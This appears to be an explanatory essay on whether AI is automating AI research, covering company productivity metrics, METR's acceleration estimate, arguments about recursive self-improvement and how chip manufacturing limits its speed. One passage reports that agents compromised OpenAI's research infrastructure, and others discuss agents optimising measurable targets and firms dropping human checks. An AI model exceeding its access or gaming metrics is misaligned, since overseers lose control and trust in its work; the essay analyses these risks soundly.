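By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before the company first released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts production code that the company can trace to Claude. The tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and other programs generate some of the rest, so people probably type well under 20 percent. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 percent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

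The typical engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code. Neither number shows who decided what the code should do, and an engineer who typed none of it may still have made all the important choices.

In September 2026 the company published a broader measure that covers research as well as code. The company used Slack messages and other internal records to grade the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to Mint, the scale runs from AL0, where people use no AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

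Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. None of the measured work reached AL5, where Claude would have to identify a problem, decide how to address it, then develop, test and deploy a solution. "Led" is therefore weaker here than in ordinary speech, because the person who writes the prompt still chooses the goal.

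OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures running time instead. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. This ratio is a poor measure of how much agents achieve, because an agent can do a week's work in an hour or waste the hour. The median researcher was also using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

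OpenAI announced in the same account that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

### Carrying out research and choosing it

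AI is already very good at research when someone else has defined success. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code faster without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs won't speed up nearly as much.

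A second test left more to the agents, which designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The agents had to find out whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

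Anthropic also tested whether models could choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It judged the model's answer better 51 percent of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for the best model in April 2026.

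These were all moments when the person had chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who always followed the model would avoid some mistakes but often give up a better idea. The models seem useful as a second opinion but far from able to direct a research programme.

OpenAI found a similar division of labour. It sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. That measure probably understates planning, since deciding to abandon a project takes fewer words than writing the code for it. Agents also needed help with execution. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more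 than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

In RAND's October 2026 report *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting on how much research companies have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much model improvement comes from AI's ideas. A company could therefore have gone further than it has disclosed without outsiders knowing.

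### Whether progress has become faster

METR researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

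METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. If that share applies to the extra progress, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice. Staff told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant, which supports RAND's finding, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

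The estimated speed-up in progress depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

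Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up could help others go faster.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, Amdahl's law would explain why the company as a whole sped up much less, since training runs still take time and, as Anthropic reports, human review of code has become a bottleneck.

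METR's findings are good evidence that better AI now helps produce better AI. It is less clear whether the help gets stronger with each round of improvement. Suppose a company now makes progress twice as fast as before. The table below compares three ways this could continue.

| What further progress does to the rate | Time to each further doubling of the rate |
|---|---|
| Every two years' worth doubles it | 12 months, then 6, then 3 … |
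| Each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last | 12 months every time |
| Nothing | No further doubling |

A single doubling of a company's speed is consistent with three cases. The first is runaway improvement. In the second, progress is still exponential but people have more time to react. In the third, the company stays twice as fast as before.

### What 25 researchers expected in 2025

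Many of the 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected AI to take over much of their work, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were in academia, and the other five worked at other companies or nonprofits. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations, so the group doesn't represent researchers in general.

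Seventeen participants described roughly the same path. AI would first become very good at programming, then carry out parts of research while people set the direction, and eventually run whole research projects. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought producing ideas would be easy and telling good ones from bad would be the hard part, which fits the results of Anthropic's next-step test fairly well.

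The main division was between companies and universities. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path from existing methods to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included doubts that it would cause explosive growth. Limited computing power came up in 11 and limited data in five.

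Participants explained this division in several ways. People at the companies said they had watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another, but also that strong believers often leave academia to join them. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. An academic who takes the subject seriously may also risk looking like a crackpot.

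Developments in the year after the interviews favored the company researchers' predictions about programming and experiments. They did much less to settle the disagreement about ideas, since people at both Anthropic and OpenAI still choose most research directions.

### The case for compounding

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI could soon take over the remaining work. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written after METR's report, puts the speed-up several months ahead of the timeline in "AI 2027", an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI automates AI research. He says a naive extrapolation has full recursive self-improvement arriving in less than a year, and he sees no clear bottlenecks.

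This extrapolation depends on METR's uncertain measurement and on how long the trend lasts. Mowshowitz grants that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear, but he points out that the speed-up surprised well-informed people. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

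Anthropic argues that improvement could compound even if AI never learns to choose research directions well. It says that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. If AI does nearly all the routine work, each researcher can direct far more of that work.

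This argument explains a large one-time increase in speed better than a continuing one. If people spend a tenth of their time directing research and AI takes over the rest of their work, they can direct ten times as many projects. After that, better agents would help only if they needed less direction or if each project achieved more. The second is quite possible, because a more capable agent might find a better solution to the same problem. But for the number of projects to keep growing, AI would have to do some of the directing.

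### The case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to be central to building its successors, but he does not expect this to cause a rapid takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he says that recursive self-improvement has three requirements: models must produce better models in a closed loop, each model must bring larger gains than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency as it continues. He thinks friction will weaken all three, and that progress will look more linear than exponential.

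One source of friction is that agents improve whatever they can measure. An agent can, for example, reduce a model's average error on a test without making the model more useful. Lambert remembers similar excitement about AutoML, software that searched for better network designs and training settings, when he was a PhD student from 2017 to 2022, though AutoML never changed his job. He expects language models to do more, but thinks the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together.

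Adding agents also helps less and less. A researcher may gain a lot from running three or four at once, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Agents based on the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert expects the same problem if a model assigns the tasks instead of a person. Someone still has to decide which projects get the company's expensive computing power, and better models won't stop people from arguing over those decisions.

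Lambert argues more generally that leading models keep getting more complicated to build, so each improvement becomes harder to make. He calls this a "complexity brake", a term from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who used it to mean that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. He says that over 90 percent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

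A model's training data, network design and later training all affect the same weights, with no interface to keep their effects separate. Two changes that each help when researchers test them separately may therefore do harm together. This argument is about architecture, but it doesn't depend on layers that an AI can't change.

Making ten times as many changes to an AI system may not produce ten times as much progress, because changes that work separately can conflict. Suppose agents find 10 changes that each pass a separate test, and any two have a 2 percent chance of conflicting, independent of the other pairs. There are 45 pairs, so the chance that all 10 changes work together is 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40 percent. With 20 changes there are 190 pairs, and the chance falls to about 2 percent. If the company could divide those 20 changes into four equal groups that didn't affect one another, only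 40 pairs could conflict, and the chance would rise to about 45 percent. Real conflicts aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

The reader who objected in 2008 that replacing one part of an AI would break the others made much the same argument about a single program. Saved copies prevent lasting damage in both cases, but a company still has to find which parts conflict, and some conflicts may appear only in a large, expensive training run.

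AI could also reduce this friction. Agents can test many combinations on small models, and companies can reorganise their training code so that fewer parts interact. Agents may be better than people at keeping track of complicated systems. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years.

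Earlier in 2026, before METR's assessment, Lambert expected a big step forward that year. The doubling METR found is therefore compatible with his view if it turns out to be a single step. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, which counts somewhat against his view. But METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

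### Which human steps are left

People remain in the process because AI can't yet do the work as well, or because the company requires a person to do or approve it. Better models could remove the first barrier, and the company can remove the second at any time unless a law or contract prevents it.

| What people still do | Evidence about AI's ability to do it | What mainly keeps people involved |
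|---|---|---|
| Choose research directions | Agents do little high-level planning, and no disclosed system sets its own agenda | AI's ability, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Judge results and next steps | Models often improve on researchers' weak choices but seldom on strong ones | AI's ability |
| Correct agents during long tasks | People intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful four- to eight-hour tasks | AI's ability |
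| Review code | Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site | Both |
| Divide up computing power | The companies have published no comparable test | Permission |
| Approve the scaling up and release of models | The companies have published no comparable test | Permission |

Limits on the models' ability seem more important at present. Anthropic's agents could start choosing their own research directions as soon as the company told them to, but the available tests suggest they would often choose worse than its best researchers. Nobody knows how long this will last. Anthropic thinks good research judgement may be just another skill that models lack at first and later learn, but it also says current training methods might never produce it.

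As AI's ability improves, more of the remaining steps will depend on permission, and companies will have a reason to drop them. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues predicted that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans". Elon Musk has said that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its Grok models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

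Dropping a human check doesn't always speed up research. If reviewers catch mistakes that agents miss, failed training runs may use up the time a company saves by not reviewing code. The company may also miss more serious problems. Sarma and colleagues note that AI research agents have access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems.

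A company can also take permissions away from its agents. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It later restored the service with more restrictions, and the computing power it used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, fell sharply. In August, further restrictions on its Astra models cut their share of that computing power by 59 percent in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction, so the restrictions slowed work on Astra much more than they slowed the company's training overall.

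## How fast improvement can run when it depends on new chips

The processor argument is stronger as a claim about speed than about what is possible, because a better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chip and someone installs it. How much this delay matters depends on which parts AI can shorten and what AI can achieve in the meantime.

### One chip from first hire to mass production

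OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a recent and unusually fast example. It is mainly for running finished models rather than training them, but it still matters for self-improvement because AI agents that do research need chips to run on. Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). Tape-out is when designers send a finished design for manufacture.

| Date | Step |
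|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the design team |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start testing the first chips |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to install the first ones |
| 2027, mostly late in the year | Mass production |

The whole process takes about three and a half years. OpenAI (2026) reports that its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes nobody has developed a comparable chip faster. A custom chip usually takes one and a half to two years to design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from first concept for the most advanced chips. OpenAI used its own models to speed up parts of the work, but its partner Broadcom also reuses a lot of circuitry from earlier chips,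 so it is unclear how much time the AI saved.

If AI had cut those nine months to zero, the process would still have taken about two years and nine months. If everything before tape-out had taken no time, most of the production would still have come about two years after tape-out.

Companies can overlap these rounds. By August 2026 a revised Jalapeño was already in the factory, with about 25 percent more performance per watt. Overlapping lets a company release chips more often, but the speed of a feedback loop depends on the time between an AI's idea for a better chip and the AI's use of that chip, which overlapping doesn't shorten.

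### What AI does in design and checking

AI has taken over more of chip design than of any other step in making chips. Google's AlphaChip, one of the earliest examples, uses reinforcement learning to arrange blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip for three generations of its AI chips. AlphaChip doesn't decide what the blocks do, as Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* points out.

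Researchers have argued for years about how good AlphaChip is. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, its creators reported that it could take under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers. A group at the University of California, San Diego, later found that an older search method and a commercial tool often did better. Google replied that the group had skipped the training on earlier chips that AlphaChip depends on, and had used much less computing power. *Nature* put a warning on the paper in 2023 and removed the warning the next year after a review. The dispute has limited bearing on the speed of self-improvement, because layout takes up only part of the design time, and the older methods are automatic too.

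Jalapeño is better evidence that AI can improve a chip's circuits. OpenAI reported that AI-assisted versions of three arithmetic circuits were 56, 21 and 10 percent better than the human versions, and that AI reduced the area of two larger units by 10 and 8 percent. These gains apply to individual circuits, so the whole chip improved by less. People were still responsible for the architecture.

The start-up Architect Labs has gone further in design but is further from a manufactured chip. Two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and the company says AI then wrote and checked the logic. The work took less than two weeks. Nobody has manufactured Redwood, which runs on a field-programmable gate array, the kind of chip Thompson used. The company projects that Redwood would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer.

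Checking a chip design takes engineers a lot of time, and the work suits AI agents because the design and its tests are both code. The three companies that dominate chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all introduced more capable agents in 2026. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys announced a platform with seven specialised agents in September and planned to release it generally by the end of the year. Conventional tools still test what the agents propose. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* notes that every figure for the time saved comes from the companies selling the agents or from their customers.

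Better checking may save more time than faster design. An error found before tape-out might take an afternoon to fix, but one found in a finished chip can require another months-long pass through the factory.

### Manufacture, packaging and installation

Chip factories build circuits in layers on silicon discs called wafers by repeatedly coating them, printing patterns with light, and etching material away. Making an advanced chip may take more than a thousand steps, and its wafer commonly spends three months or more in the factory. Jalapeño's engineers began testing real chips about six months after tape-out. AI can help schedule the machines and find the causes of defects, but it can't make a chemical reaction or a heating step arbitrarily fast.

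The next step is packaging, which for AI chips usually means mounting the processor and its memory close together on a shared base. This step limits how many chips a company can get. According to t.media, demand for the main packaging method at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is growing by about 80 percent a year, and TSMC is trying to triple its capacity.

Adding factories takes even longer. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". TSMC's next factories for chips of Jalapeño's type should start production in 2027 and 2028, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Any AI improvement made today would come too late to affect most of that construction.

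A new manufacturing process adds a further delay. 3DTested's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter* reports Wei's estimate that customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip for a new process, then another year or two to reach high-volume production. AI could probably speed up the learning more than the move to high-volume production.

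Finally, the chips need a building with enough cooling and electricity. Shan and colleagues say that connecting to the power grid often takes longer than obtaining the hardware or constructing the building, so some companies generate electricity on site with gas turbines. Installation can be quick when a company is willing to pay. Elon Musk's xAI got its first Colossus data centre running in 122 days in 2024, in an existing factory building. A more efficient chip can also avoid part of the delay, because it does more calculations with the power a data centre already has.

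### Why the length of a round matters

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the generation time largely determines how explosive self-improvement can be. Economists often model AI progress with an equation in which ability, A, grows at a rate that depends on its current level:

dA/dt = kAʳ

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. People use the equation to describe growth that gets extremely fast before something stops it, and few, if any, take the infinity literally.

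The equation assumes that each tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. Ord points out that real improvement comes in rounds, so the ability after one round depends on the ability at the end of the round before:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

With r = 2, k = 1, a starting ability of 1 and time in years, the continuous equation gives infinite ability after one year. With one round a year and f(A) = A², ability instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is finite at every date because only a finite number of rounds have happened by then.

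A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If Tₙ is the length of round n, Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any limit.

Larger gains per round can't produce a singularity if the rounds stay too long. The rounds must shrink toward zero, and they must do so quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Suppose round n takes 12/n months, so the rounds last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on. The total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Even so, the AI completes 3 rounds by the end of the second year, 10 by the end of the third and 30 by the end of the fourth. If each round doubles its ability, it has improved by factors of 8, about 1,000 and about a billion by those dates.

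Ord also describes a chip example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they improve, and their first doubling of chip speed takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, with a singularity after four years. The table compares this with versions in which manufacturing sets a minimum length for each round.

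| Length of each round | Speed after 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always two years | 2× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| Halves each time, but never below one year | 2× | 4× | 8× | 32× |
| Halves each time, but never below three months | 2× | 4× | 32× | 8,192× |
| Halves each time, with no minimum | 2× | 4× | No limit | – |

Ord thinks it very likely that each round of improvement has some minimum length. Growth might then be faster than exponential while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and level off as improvements run out. He doubts that very short loops could avoid this pattern. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but that alone would probably soon stop helping if its model never changed. Experiments with scaffolds so far are consistent with this.

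The lack of a singularity is only a little reassuring. Ord notes that if AI made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances. His result is more useful for showing what to measure. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, because no one can tell from rising growth rates alone whether a singularity is coming. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising in the same way, ability would still be finite at every date.

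### Three feedback loops

Forethought, the research organisation that published Ord's paper, distinguishes three ways better AI could lead to more AI progress. AI improves the methods for building and running AI in the software loop, designs better chips in the chip technology loop, and helps make more chips in the chip production loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The times in the table come from Ord's examples, Jalapeño's schedule and Wei's estimates.

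| Loop | Time for one round at present | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds for a scaffold, months for a large new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Several years for a new chip, decades for a new way of printing circuits | About 65% |
| Chip production | Three to five years for a factory to be built and reach full output | About 80% |

The slowest loop gets the best odds because the percentages concern whether progress would keep accelerating, not how soon. Software researchers need new ideas, which may get harder to find, but a company can double its chip output by building more factories of a kind it already understands. If AI and robots did the building, the extra chips could run more AI to direct still more building. These odds are judgements that assume more automation than chip factories have reached.

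Some companies are trying to speed up the chip technology loop. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who helped create AlphaChip, left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million in January 2026, according to VKTR. Jon Peddie Research's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* describes their plan for AI to design chips that train better AI, which will then design better chips. However, the company's product is for design, and making the loop fast would also require shortening the time after tape-out.

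### Computers have helped design computers for decades

Part of the chip technology loop is old. The forum user rwallace (2010) pointed out in *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* that engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. This was already a form of recursive self-improvement, rwallace argued, and it had produced steady exponential growth instead of an explosion. In rwallace's view, this was because each new generation took about twice as much computing power to design as the one before, which used up the benefit of faster computers.

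A commenter called saturn replied that a process can't go faster than its slowest step, and that the slowest step in chip design was still human thinking. If AI removed that step, saturn argued, another equally slow one would not necessarily take its place. rwallace expected other bottlenecks to appear, because even a very intelligent designer needs feedback from the real world.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of this loop by asking how much progress would slow down if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018. He guessed that the time to double chip power would change from 18 months to only 19 or 17, and concluded that the loop was weak. One commenter objected that engineers couldn't simulate a modern chip on a 1998 computer. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could easily afford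 to connect many old computers. But in the 2010 discussion soreff, who worked on chip design software, said the software's running time was a major bottleneck for designers. The loop may therefore have been stronger than Yudkowsky thought, although nobody ran the experiment.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with engineers who were themselves software running on the chips they designed. Each improvement to the chips would also speed up the engineers, so chips 64 times as fast would make them work 64 times as fast. AI agents that design chips are beginning to make this real, so the historical record is a poor guide to what happens once these agents do most of the design work.

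But his example also assumed that robots and sensors would get faster along with the engineers. Without that assumption, the engineers would finish a design in a week and then wait months for a factory. At least in this case, rwallace was right that another bottleneck would appear. Intel's engineers already faced that wait, but it mattered less when a design took years.

### Improving software while waiting for chips

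A company can keep improving its AI while it waits for new chips. Jalapeño's software improved quickly after the chips arrived. Shan and colleagues found that at some settings the chip produced text more than twice as fast after less than two weeks of further work, and OpenAI's programming agent wrote much of the code. Early gains on a new chip are unusually easy, but none of these required changing the hardware.

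The earlier estimate was that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the gain over one hardware round of three and a half years would be roughly 47-fold, or about 2,200-fold if AI doubled the speed of progress throughout. By comparison, Nvidia's Rubin system does about 5.4 times as much work per unit of power as its Blackwell system, according to performance claims that Shan and colleagues cite. Companies would also keep receiving chips they had already ordered, so their computing power wouldn't stay fixed.

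These figures probably overstate what software could do with a fixed supply of chips, because researchers achieved the threefold rate while their supply was growing. AI agents would also compete with experiments for the same machines.

A fixed supply of chips also makes it harder to shorten the software loop. Suppose a company trains its main model for 90 days and wants to cut this to 9 without adding chips. It needs a tenfold gain in efficiency, which would take about two years at the old rate, and the resulting model would be about as good as the original. The company can use each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs or to train a better model, but it can't use the same part of the gain for both.

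Slow hardware therefore firmly limits improvement loops that need new chips, but limits software loops much less. It could still hold back a software loop considerably if progress depends on large experiments. If small experiments are enough, AI might improve a great deal before the first chip it designed reached a data centre. In that case, the sceptics' expectation of gradual improvement depends on software gains running out within the few years it takes to make a new chip, and we can't tell whether they will from how long the chip takes.
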